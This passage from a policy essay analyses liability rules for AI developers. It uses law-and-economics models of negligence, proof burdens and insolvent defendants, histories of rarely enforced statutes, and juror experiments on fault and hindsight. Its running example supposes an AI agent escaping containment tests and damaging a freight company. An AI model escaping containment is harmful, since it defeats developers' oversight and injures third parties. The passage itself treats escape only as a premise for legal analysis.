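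Suppose the developer can run one, two or three rounds of containment tests, at $30,000 a round. The chance that its agent then escapes and costs the freight company $600,000 is 20 percent after one round, 10 percent after two and 7 percent after three. The last two columns show the developer's own expected cost and, in brackets, the chance that a court holds it liable after an escape.

| Rounds | Cost of tests | Expected harm | Total for society | Developer's total if more testing helps a lot in court | Developer's total if it hardly helps |
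|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 | $138,000 (90%) | $66,000 (30%) |
| Two | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 | $96,000 (60%) | $75,000 (25%) |
| Three | $90,000 | $42,000 | $132,000 | $94,200 (10%) | $98,400 (20%) |

Two rounds of testing are best for society. The developer runs a third, mainly to protect itself from a verdict, if testing helps a lot in court, and stops after one if testing hardly helps there.

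Multiplying damages works in the second case. A developer that runs two rounds has a one-in-four chance of liability, so if the court awards four times the loss, two rounds become the cheapest choice. In the first case the same formula backfires, because higher damages give the developer even more reason to run the third round. Cutting damages by a tenth would bring it back to two. Calfee and Craswell show that the usual multiplier is correct if damages cover only the extra harm caused by the lapse. If a negligent defendant pays for all the harm, the multiplier should be smaller, and sometimes below one. Craswell (1999) later found in *Deterrence and Damages* that the best penalty could also be higher than the usual formula gives, depending on the penalty regime.

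A developer's incentive to take care depends less on how often claimants win overall than on how much being careful improves its odds in court. When the main evidence of care stays inside the company and courts see little beyond the damage, being careful hardly changes those odds, so the developer takes too little care. A regulator that pursues the worst offenders first gives developers more reason to be careful. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), more uncertainty hurts firms when larger departures from the law are more likely to bring enforcement.

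### Who should have to produce the evidence

A court can also decide which side has to bring the evidence. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat the burden of production as a way to keep lawsuits cheap. They assume that both sides know what the evidence shows. The side with the burden therefore presents the evidence only if it helps, and the other side presents nothing. To keep expected costs down, the claimant should carry the burden of proving carelessness when

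(probability of carelessness) × (claimant's cost of proving it) < (probability of care) × (defendant's cost of proving it).

The probabilities are the court's estimates once it knows what kind of accident happened. In Hay and Spier's example, 90 percent of people take care, and evidence costs the claimant 50 percent more than it costs the defendant. The claimant should still carry the burden of proof unless such an accident is at least six times as likely after carelessness as after care. A surgical instrument left inside a patient would probably meet that threshold. Courts already shift the burden in such cases under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself").

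The costs of proof are much more lopsided in the freight company's case. Proving the developer's fault would cost the company $400,000. If the developer could prove its own care for $40,000, because it knows which files matter, the ratio would be ten to one. With the same 90 percent rate of care, the developer should then bear the burden of proof even if agents escape from careful and careless companies equally often. Discovery doesn't remove the difference in cost, because the claimant still has to search files that the developer already knows are useless.

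Hay and Spier point out that if the burden of proof moves to the defendant, a claimant with no case might sue anyway, hoping the defendant will settle to avoid the expense of proving its innocence.

They also find that who carries the burden of proof does not affect how much care defendants take, provided that the standard of care is efficient, both sides know the evidence, and presenting it costs little compared with the stakes. The freight company has not seen the developer's files, and its lawyers would cost more than its claim is worth. If it carries the burden, it won't sue, and the developer can count on that when deciding how many tests to run.

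Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, recommends nearly the opposite. He finds that a dispute over evidence most affects a party's behaviour when the other party, here the freight company, carries the burden of proof. His result concerns the incentive that such a dispute creates, so it seems less useful where the claimant cannot afford to begin one.

### How strong the evidence should be

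The law must also set how convincing the evidence has to be. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that the usual threshold of more than 50 percent probability has almost no bearing on whether a verdict does any good. A lower threshold deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless and useful ones because people fear being punished by mistake, an effect known as chilling. Kaplow compares setting the threshold to deciding on surgery, where doctors consider both how likely the disease is and what the operation would do for a sick patient and to a healthy one.

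On this view, courts should accept weaker evidence where the harm is extreme, the threat of liability would prevent much of it, and little useful activity is at risk. Illinois's SB 3444 instead protects developers from liability for anything short of recklessness once losses reach $1 billion. Kaplow's argument doesn't show that the bill is wrong, because discouraging useful activity could also cause large losses. Ramakrishnan observes that a model good at finding software flaws may help defenders more than attackers, and the developer collects only part of that benefit. Kaplow says that recommending a threshold for any particular field would require evidence that is not readily available.

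Other economists view the ordinary standard of proof, a 50 percent threshold, more favorably. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) models disputes in which each side may distort the evidence. In this model, the threshold can still lead to efficient care if courts also apply the common-law rules for excluding evidence. When it leads to inefficient care instead, telling courts which side has the burden of proof helps.

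### Developers that cannot pay

In the models so far, the developer can always pay what it owes. Shavell's 1986 model deals with defendants who cannot, whom lawyers call "judgment proof". Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all a court can take. Shavell (2005) points out that such people take too little care and engage in the dangerous activity too often.

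Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem at the scale of AI with a developer that has less than $1 trillion in assets and can release a model in one of two ways. The first carries a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in property damage. The second is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it has reason to choose the more profitable release.

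Shavell found that when a company's assets are worth less than the harm it could cause, negligence encourages care better than strict liability does, provided that courts can tell whether the company took care. Under strict liability, taking more care only reduces the chance that the company will lose its assets. Under negligence, meeting the standard of care removes the liability altogether, so a company may still choose to comply even if its assets are well below the possible harm. If its assets are small enough, though, it will be careless under either rule.

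Ramakrishnan relies on this result to argue for negligence over strict liability for catastrophic harm, and he gives figures in a footnote. In his example, a developer has assets of $5 billion, and its model could cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can leave the risk at 2 percent or choose one of three safety regimes. The costs are for a single decision. Society's total in the table below is the cost of the regime plus the risk times $200 billion. The developer's total replaces the $200 billion with $5 billion, the most it can lose.

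| Safety regime | Cost | Risk | Total for society | Developer's total under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would want the comprehensive regime. Under strict liability the developer picks the basic one, because $60 million is its lowest total.

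Now suppose that the rule is negligence and that reasonable care means the advanced regime. Let q be the chance that, after a catastrophe, claimants prove that the developer fell short. The advanced regime costs the developer $50 million and protects it from liability. The basic regime costs $10 million plus q times $50 million, and doing nothing costs q times $100 million. The developer's cheapest choice is therefore

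- the advanced regime if q is above 0.8
- the basic regime if q is between 0.2 and 0.8
- no safety regime if q is below 0.2.

Negligence beats strict liability in this example only if claimants can prove a lapse more than four times in five. That rate is hard to reach because q covers everything that must go right for them, from the survival of the records to the verdict. If they can prove a lapse less than one time in five, negligence does worse than strict liability.

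Wrong verdicts against careful developers raise the required value of q further. If a developer with the advanced regime still has a 20 percent chance of losing in court, q must exceed 0.9 for the regime to be worth buying. If that chance is 40 percent, the regime is not worth buying at any value of q.

A stricter legal standard would not help. Suppose reasonable care means the comprehensive regime and claimants are certain to prove any lapse, so that q is 1. The comprehensive regime costs $200 million, while the developer's expected cost is $100 million if it does nothing and $60 million if it adopts the basic regime. The developer therefore breaches the standard and takes basic care. If q was already above 0.8, raising the standard from advanced to comprehensive would make the developer less careful. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer "a significant rational incentive"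 to adopt both of the stronger regimes, but his own figures do not support this for the comprehensive regime. He adds that the incentive's strength depends on how well courts' judgments of reasonable care track the reductions in risk, but even perfect tracking cannot make it worth spending $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $100 million.

Multiplying damages by 1/q does not fix this. If q is 0.5, the court would double the award to $400 billion, but the developer would still have only $5 billion to lose, so none of its totals would change. A developer that could pay the full $200 billion would hardly need the multiplier, because it would meet a standard requiring the advanced regime whenever q was above 0.02, and one requiring the comprehensive regime whenever q was above 0.15.

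In this example, the developer will meet an advanced standard only if its assets multiplied by q exceed $4 billion, and a comprehensive one only if they exceed $30 billion. Better evidence raises q, but q cannot go above 1, so evidence can only partly make up for a shortage of assets. The largest developers are worth far more than $5 billion, but much of that value comes from expected future business, which a catastrophe could destroy long before a court gave judgment.

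Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, dispute that negligence copes better than strict liability, both when defendants cannot pay and when victims never sue. In a more realistic version of the standard model, they find that negligence may lead to less care than strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches a similar result for cases where care costs money, whereas Shavell assumed for simplicity that care does not use up the injurer's assets. Dropping that assumption makes little difference here, because even the comprehensive regime uses only 4 percent of the developer's assets.

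Shavell considers compulsory insurance as one remedy. Under strict liability, an insurer that could check the developer's safety regime would charge $200 million if the regime was comprehensive and $1 billion if it was advanced, before adding its own costs and profit. The developer would then choose the comprehensive regime. If the insurer could not check, the premium would not depend on what the developer did, so the developer would have no reason to spend anything on safety. An insurer that foresaw this would charge $4 billion. Insurance therefore needs much the same evidence of care as a negligence trial, but an insurer can demand it before anything goes wrong and refuse cover if the developer doesn't provide it. The insurer would also have to be able to pay $200 billion, or its own assets would limit the payout.

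Legislators could instead require developers to hold a minimum level of assets. Strict liability would lead the developer in the example to choose the comprehensive regime if it had at least $37.5 billion at stake. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that asset requirements may shut out people whose activity is worthwhile. A $37.5 billion minimum would exclude a company with $5 billion, even though it could easily afford the comprehensive regime and the remaining $200 million of expected harm. Shavell also discusses making parent companies or shareholders liable, which works if they have their own assets and some control over the developer's actions. Direct safety regulation does not depend on the developer's assets.

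### Reputation, managers and legal costs

These calculations include only damages and the cost of safety. Companies also fear for their reputation, and Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of empirical research saying that several studies found this fear deters them more than the money at stake in lawsuits. A finding of fault can hurt a company's reputation more than a strict liability verdict. As Deffains and Fluet (2012) explain, outsiders learn from a finding of fault that the company took too little care, but they may learn from a strict liability verdict only that it caused harm. The effect should be strongest for harms the size of the freight company's, since a developer that survives a lawsuit still has customers to lose. It adds less deterrence in the $200 billion case, where the developer is bankrupt anyway.

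The economic models also treat a developer as a single person. But a manager who releases an AI model early may get the credit and leave the company before any trial. Other managers have more to lose than the company does, particularly if they face prison, and Shavell suggests criminal penalties where the threat to someone's assets isn't enough to deter them. Ramakrishnan adds that a negligence rule helps a company's lawyers argue for testing, because they can tell its leaders that good testing may save the firm from insolvency. They could not say that under strict liability, although testing would still make a disaster less likely. The lawyers might also advise against putting some risks in writing.

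Legal costs matter even in the largest cases. If the developer's $5 billion had to cover $200 billion in losses, and every victim filed a claim, each would recover 2.5% of their losses. The freight company would get $15,000 for its $600,000 loss, far less than a lawsuit would cost it. Victims would have to share the cost of proving fault or leave the case to an attorney general.

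## Statutes that went unenforced because an element could not be proved

The economic models do not show how often claimants prove fault. Under some older statutes, they almost never did. Lawyers call a law a dead letter when it remains in force but hardly anyone enforces it successfully. US water pollution law before 1972, the English law of corporate manslaughter before 2008 and the US ban on manipulating commodity prices before 2011 were all close to dead letters. Each contained an element that the available evidence rarely proved, and legislators eventually changed all three.

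### Water pollution in the United States

Under the Water Pollution Control Act of 1948, the Justice Department had to prove that a specific polluter had endangered people's health or welfare in a neighbouring state. Andreen (2003), in *The Evolution of Water Pollution Control in the United States*, calls this "a particularly difficult task". It came at the end of a slow procedure that required officials to send the polluter two notices, hold a public hearing and get the consent of the state where the pollution began. In the eight years before Congress amended this procedure, the federal government never used it.

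Amendments in 1956 ended the polluting state's veto but required a conference with state officials before any hearing. In 1965 Congress required states to set water quality standards, which capped the pollution in a given stretch of river. Because the cap applied to the river and not to each polluter, enforcers still had to show which polluter had pushed the river past it.

Suppose the standard allows 100 units of waste in a river and ten factories discharge 13 units each. The total is 130 units, which exceeds the standard. But any one factory can point out that without its waste the total would still be 117 units, which is also over the limit. The government could rarely even have that argument, because it had almost no data on the location, size or contents of industrial discharges.

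Andreen counts 51 enforcement conferences between 1956 and 1971. Three or four led to a hearing (the article gives both figures), and only one case, against the city of St. Joseph, Missouri, reached court. By the end of 1970, officials had issued 14 notices of violation under the 1965 standards, and none had led to anything beyond an informal conference.

The 1972 amendments, now known as the Clean Water Act, shifted the main limit from pollution in the river to discharges from each outlet. Anyone who wanted to discharge a pollutant needed a permit that capped what the outlet could release. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Environmental Protection Agency v. California ex rel. State Water Resources Control Board* (1976), enforcers no longer had "to work backward from an overpolluted body of water" to find out who was responsible. If each of the ten factories has a permit for 10 units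 and discharges 13, each breaks the law, and nobody has to study the river to prove it. Regulators could also inspect plants and require them to report their own discharges, so the permit system produced much of the evidence needed to enforce it.

Federal cases then became routine. By its own count, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) referred 137 civil water cases to the Justice Department in fiscal year 1978 alone, whereas the conference procedure had led to only one court case in all the years it was used. A referral is only a request to sue, so it did not necessarily lead to a win.

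### Corporate manslaughter in the United Kingdom

In English law, it has long been manslaughter to kill someone through gross negligence, which is carelessness bad enough for a jury to call criminal. When the defendant was a company, the difficulty was deciding whose carelessness counted. The identification doctrine treated only the few people who directed a company as the company itself, so a court could convict the company only if one of them was personally guilty of manslaughter.

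On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A judicial inquiry severely criticised the operator, P&O European Ferries, and prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. The trial judge accepted that a company could commit manslaughter, but he directed the jury to acquit P&O and the five most senior defendants because the evidence was insufficient to convict anyone whose guilt could be treated as the company's.

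The Law Commission's *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996), a report by the official law reform body for England and Wales, notes that no single person at the company had been responsible for safety. Prosecutors therefore had no obvious director to convict, and one of the company's worst failings helped its defence. The report also relays a commentator's warning that a company could escape liability more easily the more it devolved power to semi-autonomous managers.

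Ten years after the ferry disaster, a high-speed train from Swansea hit a freight train at Southall in west London, killing seven passengers. The driver had missed two warning signals, and the two safety systems that should have caught his mistake were switched off. Great Western Trains had let the train run that way with only one person in the cab. According to Personnel Today, a trade magazine, prosecutors could identify the chief executive as ultimately responsible. That did not make him guilty of manslaughter, and the judge ruled that the company could be guilty of it only if an individual was. The company then pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence over the same journey, and the judge fined it £1.5 million for "a serious fault of senior management".

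The Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal to review the ruling. In *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), the court held that prosecutors can prove gross negligence without evidence of the defendant's state of mind. It also refused to let prosecutors add up several managers' lesser failings. On the main point, it agreed with the trial judge that identification remained the only basis for convicting a company of gross negligence manslaughter at common law, according to LCCSA's *Attorney-General's Reference (No.2 of 1999)* (2000), a solicitors' association's case summary. The manslaughter case over Southall therefore failed because of a rule about whose conduct counted, not because prosecutors lacked proof of anyone's state of mind.

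Roper (2022), in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, reports that 30 companies were charged under the law that the Act replaced and eight were convicted, all of them small. The first conviction came only in 1994, against a one-man business.

The 2007 Act, which came into force in April 2008, removed the need for a guilty individual. Prosecutors must prove that the way an organisation managed or organised its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of a duty of care. They must also show that senior management played a substantial part in the breach, but they can combine the failings of several senior managers to do so.

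Roper counted 42 organisations charged under the Act across the UK by April 2021, and 29 convictions. The conviction rate had by then risen from 27 to 69 percent. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter* lists 40 prosecutions and 29 guilty outcomes in England and Wales from 2011 to 2023. *Deadly Oversight* (Holder, 2024) reports 43 prosecutions and 32 guilty outcomes there by June 2024.

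Holder, who campaigned for a corporate killing law, complains that the cases involve "business minnows". Roper's figures largely support this. Of the 29 convicted companies, 86 percent had a turnover of £10 million or less, and many had structures that the old law could already handle. The first company convicted under the Act had eight employees and a sole director, who was on site shortly before the death.

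Prosecutors have had little success against large defendants. Of the 42 organisations prosecuted, six had a turnover above £50 million, and courts convicted one of them, CAV Aerospace (17 percent). They convicted 28 of the other 36 (78 percent). Six cases are too few to measure the gap precisely.

Roper thinks the senior management condition is not the main reason that cases against large organisations have failed. Large organisations can afford better lawyers, and one hospital trust's successful defence cost nearly £500,000. Prosecutors can also accept a guilty plea to a health and safety offence, which requires only that the organisation exposed people to an unreasonable risk. They did so in several of the failed cases. This is plausible, but the condition may still contribute, because a prosecutor who doubts that it can be proved has more reason to accept the lesser plea.

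Since June 2026 prosecutors have had another route. Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that an organisation now commits an offence whenever a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Prosecutors using this route must again identify a guilty individual, but they can look among a wider group of managers than the old doctrine allowed.

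### Commodity price manipulation in the United States

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) polices US trading in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something such as wheat or electricity later at a price fixed now. To establish the traditional offence of price manipulation, the CFTC must prove that the trader was able to influence prices, that an artificial price existed, that the trader caused it, and that the trader specifically intended to create an artificial price.

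A price is artificial if it does not reflect legitimate supply and demand. Nobody can observe the price that the market would have reached without the trader's orders, so each side hires economists to estimate it. Intent is no easier to prove, because a trader who wants to move the price can place the same large order as one who wants the electricity.

In 1998, Anthony DiPlacido, a New York floor broker, traded electricity futures around the close of trading for a client that stood to gain from moving the closing price. The CFTC had recordings of his phone calls with the client's traders, evidence that manipulation cases often lack. It found him liable in 2008, and a federal appeals court upheld that finding in 2009. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said in 2010 that the agency had won only one manipulation prosecution in 35 years. That count excludes settlements, and defendants can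 pay large sums to settle a charge that the agency seldom proves at trial. In 2007, BP agreed to pay about $303 million in civil and criminal settlements that included a propane manipulation case.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the CFTC a broader power modelled on securities fraud law. Under Rule 180.1, adopted in 2011, the agency can pursue intentional or reckless manipulation or deception without proving an artificial price. A trader is reckless if he departs so far from ordinary care that it is very hard to believe he didn't know what he was doing. The agency can therefore argue from his conduct, without needing a recording of him explaining his reasons. In the first settlement under the rule, in 2013, JPMorgan paid $100 million and admitted that its traders had acted recklessly in the "London Whale" affair, a huge loss on credit derivatives.

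A count of later successes would be hard to compare with Chilton's single case because many cases settle. The count would also mix manipulation with much simpler charges, since a federal appeals court held in 2019 that the new power also covers ordinary fraud. *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018) is more informative. The agency sued under the old offence over trading in 2011 and lost at trial because it had not proved that the price was artificial.

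### False claims against the government

The False Claims Act makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the US government. Since 1986 "knowingly" has covered actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government need not prove specific intent to defraud. Claimants must still prove one of these mental states, and they do so, or come close enough to obtain a settlement, hundreds of times a year. The Justice Department reported 558 settlements and judgments in fiscal year 2024, worth more than $2.9 billion.

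In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), whistleblowers alleged that pharmacies gave many customers discounts while reporting higher prices to government health programmes as their "usual and customary" ones. A lower court had sided with the companies because their reading of that phrase was objectively reasonable, whatever they had believed at the time. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the companies' actual beliefs mattered. If a company thought its claims were false when it submitted them, it cannot defend itself by later finding a reasonable interpretation under which they were true.

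The ruling makes internal messages more important because they show what people believed at the time. But proving knowledge doesn't always win the case. In SuperValu's 2025 trial, the jury found that the company had knowingly submitted false claims, but that the whistleblowers had not proved that the government lost money as a result.

The Act also has advantages that the other three laws lacked. Every case begins with a written claim for payment, so nobody has to search for the defendant's statement. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and typically keep 15 to 30 percent of the recovery, which gives insiders a strong reason to bring documents. Damages are triple the government's loss. A recklessness standard without these features might produce far fewer cases.

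### Other explanations for weak enforcement

The three rarely enforced statutes are a poor sample for estimating how often a hard-to-prove element keeps a statute from being enforced, because they are well known for having failed. Comparing each law before and after its reform doesn't isolate the element's effect either, since other things changed at about the same time.

| Reform | Element removed or eased | Other changes at about the same time |
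|---|---|---|
| Water pollution, 1972 | Tracing a polluted river to one polluter | A new federal agency; reporting by polluters; lawsuits by citizens |
| Corporate manslaughter, 2007 | A guilty individual who embodied the company | Public bodies covered; average fines rose roughly tenfold |
| Commodity manipulation, 2010–11 | Specific intent and an artificial price | Swaps covered; rewards for whistleblowers |
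| False claims, 1986 | Intent to defraud, which some courts had required | Triple damages; larger rewards for whistleblowers |

Southall is a better test because nearly everything except the legal element stayed the same. The same prosecutors charged the same company over the same crash, and the manslaughter charges failed while the health and safety charge succeeded. Neither political will nor a shortage of money or evidence can explain the difference. Of these histories, Southall is the strongest sign that one badly chosen element can defeat a good case.

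The water record is harder to interpret. Only one case reached court under the conference procedure, so there was no series of rulings rejecting the government's tracing evidence. Officials may have held back because they expected to lose, but Andreen also says that many of them believed in negotiation and were reluctant to act where a state objected. State officials found the conferences embarrassing and often objected.

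Money seems to have mattered less than the need to trace pollution to a particular discharger. The federal water pollution agency had 1,537 employees when it became independent of the Public Health Service in the mid-1960s and 2,670 by the time it joined the EPA in 1970, but the extra staff took no water quality case past an informal conference. During the same years, officials made some progress by reviving the Refuse Act of 1899, which banned putting refuse into navigable waters without a permit and did not require tracing. The U.S. Supreme Court later said that this direct approach had proved helpful, despite its gaps.

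Political will also mattered. Soon after the EPA opened, its first head, William Ruckelshaus, sent violation notices to Atlanta, Cleveland and Detroit under the old, supposedly unworkable law. Removing the tracing problem did not guarantee steady enforcement either. The EPA's water referrals fell from 137 in 1978 to 37 in 1981, although the permits and burden of proof had not changed. Some of that drop probably reflects a backlog of polluters who had missed a 1977 deadline for installing treatment, but the drop is too large to dismiss on that basis.

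The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 applies throughout the UK, but by 2021 Scotland had had no prosecutions under it, while Northern Ireland, with fewer than two million people, had five convictions. Roper suggests that Scottish prosecutors may be less willing to use an offence based on English legal concepts.

Great Western Trains paid £1.5 million for the lesser offence, so the prospect of a small fine was not what stopped the manslaughter case against it. Small penalties could discourage prosecutors from spending years on a case, and fines under the old manslaughter law averaged about £35,500, but the companies that paid them were small.

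The evidence suggests that even a well-funded and determined enforcer will fail if it cannot prove a required element, as happened at Southall. Removing that element makes cases possible, but someone still has to bring them.

### What carries over to AI developers

A statute with a mental element can be enforced, as the False Claims Act shows. The water law did not require proof of what the polluter knew, and the test for gross negligence at Southall was objective. These histories therefore give little reason to think that an AI statute must fail because it requires knowledge or recklessness, but more reason to worry about laws that require a particular purpose. Texas's TRAIGA requires the state to show that a developer "intentionally aims" at a forbidden result. The state faces much the same difficulty as the CFTC did, but without the profit motive that made a trader's purpose easier to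 guess.

The identification problem arises mostly in English law. In the United States, employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, and federal prosecutors can convict a company of a crime committed by an ordinary employee who was acting within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If the freight company sues there for negligence, it does not have to identify a careless director.

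But a claimant seeking punitive damages in California faces a rule very like the old English one. An officer, director or managing agent of the developer must have committed, authorised or ratified the misconduct, or must have knowingly kept on an unfit employee. The state's courts define a managing agent as someone with real authority over corporate policy. Suppose the engineer reported the flaw to a team leader, who ran the test anyway to save a week. The team leader was reckless but may be too junior to count as a managing agent. A developer can therefore reduce its exposure to punitive damages by leaving such decisions to junior staff. A statute that uses recklessness should state whose recklessness counts, and whether the claimant can combine what different people knew.

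The tracing problem will return if a law makes developers responsible only for a general outcome, such as the overall level of AI-assisted hacking. Many models may have contributed to it, and each developer could argue, like the factories on the river, that the outcome would have been just as bad without its model. A law could avoid this by regulating what each developer does, for instance by forbidding tests of an agent's hacking skills on any network with a route to the internet. To prove that the developer in the running example violated this rule, an enforcer would need the network's configuration and the date of the test, and could bring the case before anybody was hurt.

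A complete set of such rules would be much harder to write for AI than for factories. Chemists can measure a factory's discharge, and in 1972 Congress could tie the limits to the best practicable technology because many plants operated in similar ways. Frontier AI has few developers and its methods change quickly, so a fixed technical limit might be obsolete before a court applied it. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by letting each developer write its own framework, which means developers largely set their own requirements.

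Permits can also protect the defendant. With few exceptions, a factory that complies with its permit counts as complying with the sections of the Clean Water Act that the permit implements, even if the permit is too lenient. An AI law that gave developers the same protection would be easy to enforce and satisfy, and its value would depend almost entirely on who set the terms.

The closest match to the False Claims Act is the ban on materially false statements in the California, New York and Illinois laws. As under the Act, the enforcer starts with a written statement and has to show what the company knew. But those laws give an employee who exposes the lie no share of the penalty, and even a share of a $1 million penalty would be small. The False Claims Act may be a greater threat to a developer that sells to the federal government. If the developer lies about its safety testing to win or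 keep a contract, and the lie is material to the government's decision to pay, an employee could sue under the Act and collect a share of triple damages.

The defendant's size also matters. By 2021, prosecutors had won one of six cases against defendants that count as large under the British sentencing guidelines, as any frontier developer would. Roper attributes that record to expensive lawyers and tempting plea deals, and both reasons would apply at least as strongly to AI companies.

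Enforcers also get better with practice, but they may get little of it with AI cases. On average, 145 people a year died at work in Great Britain during the decade that Roper studied. Even so, some regions had several manslaughter prosecutions and others had none, which Roper attributes to differences in experience among local police and safety inspectors. If an attorney general can act only after an AI disaster, the office may have no experience proving such a charge when its first case arrives. Duties that a developer can breach without hurting anyone, such as running a promised test on time, would give the office smaller cases to learn from.

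## Experiments on how jurors apply fault standards

Unlike an enforcement agency, which can learn from its earlier cases, most jurors have never heard a case before. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested how 1,326 American adults judge states of mind. Only 18 percent of them had ever sat on a criminal jury.

### Telling knowledge from recklessness

The researchers wrote 30 short stories about a man named John who does something that turns out badly, such as dropping planks on a bike trail. Each story had five versions, in which John acted purposefully, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or blamelessly, and the text stated what he was thinking. In one experiment, 201 people read one version of each story and matched it to a definition taken from Colorado's jury instructions. They chose correctly for 78 percent of the purposeful versions and 88 percent of the blameless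 ones, but for only 50 percent of the knowing, 48 percent of the negligent and 40 percent of the reckless versions. Guessing would have been right about 20 percent of the time. People labelled the reckless versions "knowing" slightly more often than "reckless". The stories were clear enough that nine criminal law professors sorted 84 percent of them correctly.

Other participants rated how much punishment John deserved, from 0 to 9. Their ratings for knowing and reckless conduct differed significantly in only six of the 30 stories, and in one of those six they punished recklessness more. Whether they saw the legal definitions once, throughout or not at all made little difference.

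In *The Language of Mens Rea* (2014), Ginther, Shen and colleagues tested clearer wording on 1,613 new participants. They removed the phrase "consciously disregards" from the definition of recklessness because it also describes someone who acts knowingly. Correct answers rose from 40 to 47 percent for the reckless stories and from 48 to 63 percent for the negligent ones, but fell from 88 to 78 percent for the blameless ones.

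The researchers later raised the figure for recklessness to 59 percent, but that result is of limited use to a court. They used only nine stories, chosen because earlier participants had done best at separating knowledge from recklessness in them. The clear gains also came from changing the facts of the stories, and a judge who rewords an instruction cannot change what an engineer knew. In one version, John had realised that harm was "very likely". When the researchers changed this to "some risk", correct answers rose from 42 to 70 percent. Even when people sorted the stories better, they punished knowing and reckless conduct about equally.

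### Knowing a fact

In those experiments, participants judged whether John knew that harm would follow. A fault element can also concern an existing fact, such as whether a developer's staff knew that a promised test had never taken place. Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoding Guilty Minds*, studied nine offences of this kind, including carrying drugs across a border. When John had looked inside the bag, participants correctly answered 81 percent of the time that he knew about the drugs. In another version, his uncle, who associates with drug dealers, pays him $100 to carry a duffel bag and says with a wink that it contains coffee. For stories with hints like these, participants answered 28 percent of the time that John knew, 40 percent that he was reckless and 30 percent that he was negligent.

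The researchers then told participants directly that John thought there was a good chance of drugs in the bag, which makes him reckless. Under a statute that mentioned no state of mind, 82 percent found such defendants guilty. When the statute included the word "knowingly", in bold and with a definition, 81 percent still did. Telling participants that the law required knowledge also seemed to make them more likely to think the defendant had it. Of those who were told, 33 percent said that the reckless defendant knew, compared with 18 percent of those who were not told what the law required.

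None of these participants was told to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Ginther and colleagues expect such an instruction would have changed the results noticeably. Still, a developer should not count on jurors to enforce a knowledge requirement strictly. The requirement may protect the developer better before trial, when a judge decides whether there is enough evidence of knowledge for a jury to consider.

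### Judging a precaution after an accident

Jurors in a negligence case must judge what looked reasonable beforehand, even though they know how things turned out. People who know that something happened tend to overestimate how likely it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect of hindsight bias on negligence judgments with 76 Stanford undergraduates. Each watched a half-hour slide show with recorded testimony about a city that had built a drawbridge. Hiring someone to operate it through the winter would cost $100,000 a year and prevent a flood that would cause $1 million in damage. Under Judge Learned Hand's test, reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the probability of that harm. Participants heard in the recording that the city should therefore hire the operator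 only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent.

One group acted as a planning committee and had to decide in advance whether the city should hire an operator. The rest acted as jurors after a flood had damaged a bakery, and heard nearly identical testimony. Of the 25 committee members, six (24 percent) wanted to hire the operator. Of the 51 jurors, 29 (57 percent) held the city liable for not hiring one. About half of the jurors also heard a warning about hindsight and instructions to imagine how events might have gone differently. Of these jurors, 56 percent held the city liable, compared with 58 percent of the others, so the warning and instructions had no visible effect.

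The groups were small, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points, by a rough calculation. Their tasks also differed slightly, because a hearing is held to decide what to do and a trial to decide whom to blame. The researchers gave no instruction on the burden of proof, which they concede may have widened the gap.

Judges seem less prone to hindsight bias than jurors, but not immune to it. Reid Hastie and the economist W. Kip Viscusi studied responses to a hypothetical railroad accident and found that judges were less affected than mock jurors, though the overall effect was still strong. They used their findings to argue that juries are bad at setting punitive damages. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, replies that the social science does not justify taking these decisions away from juries. Moving AI cases from juries to judges would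 probably reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

Hindsight could be a bigger problem in AI cases than in the flood experiment. There, a meteorologist described 60 years of water levels, which gave jurors evidence to weigh against their knowledge of the flood. No comparable record exists for escapes by AI agents. If the freight company sued, jurors would have to estimate the risk before the escape from a few tests and incidents, while knowing that this agent did escape.

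Kamin and Rachlinski expect companies to respond to hindsight bias by spending too much on safety. This is plausible if a developer can pay for the harm it causes. But in the economic example, where a developer has $5 billion in assets and its model could cause $200 billion in damage, frequent verdicts against careful developers led the developer to spend less on safety.

### Companies that write down the risk

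In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over severe burns to people in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. According to Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis*, the award arose partly because the company had analysed the fire risks and the cost of changing the design.

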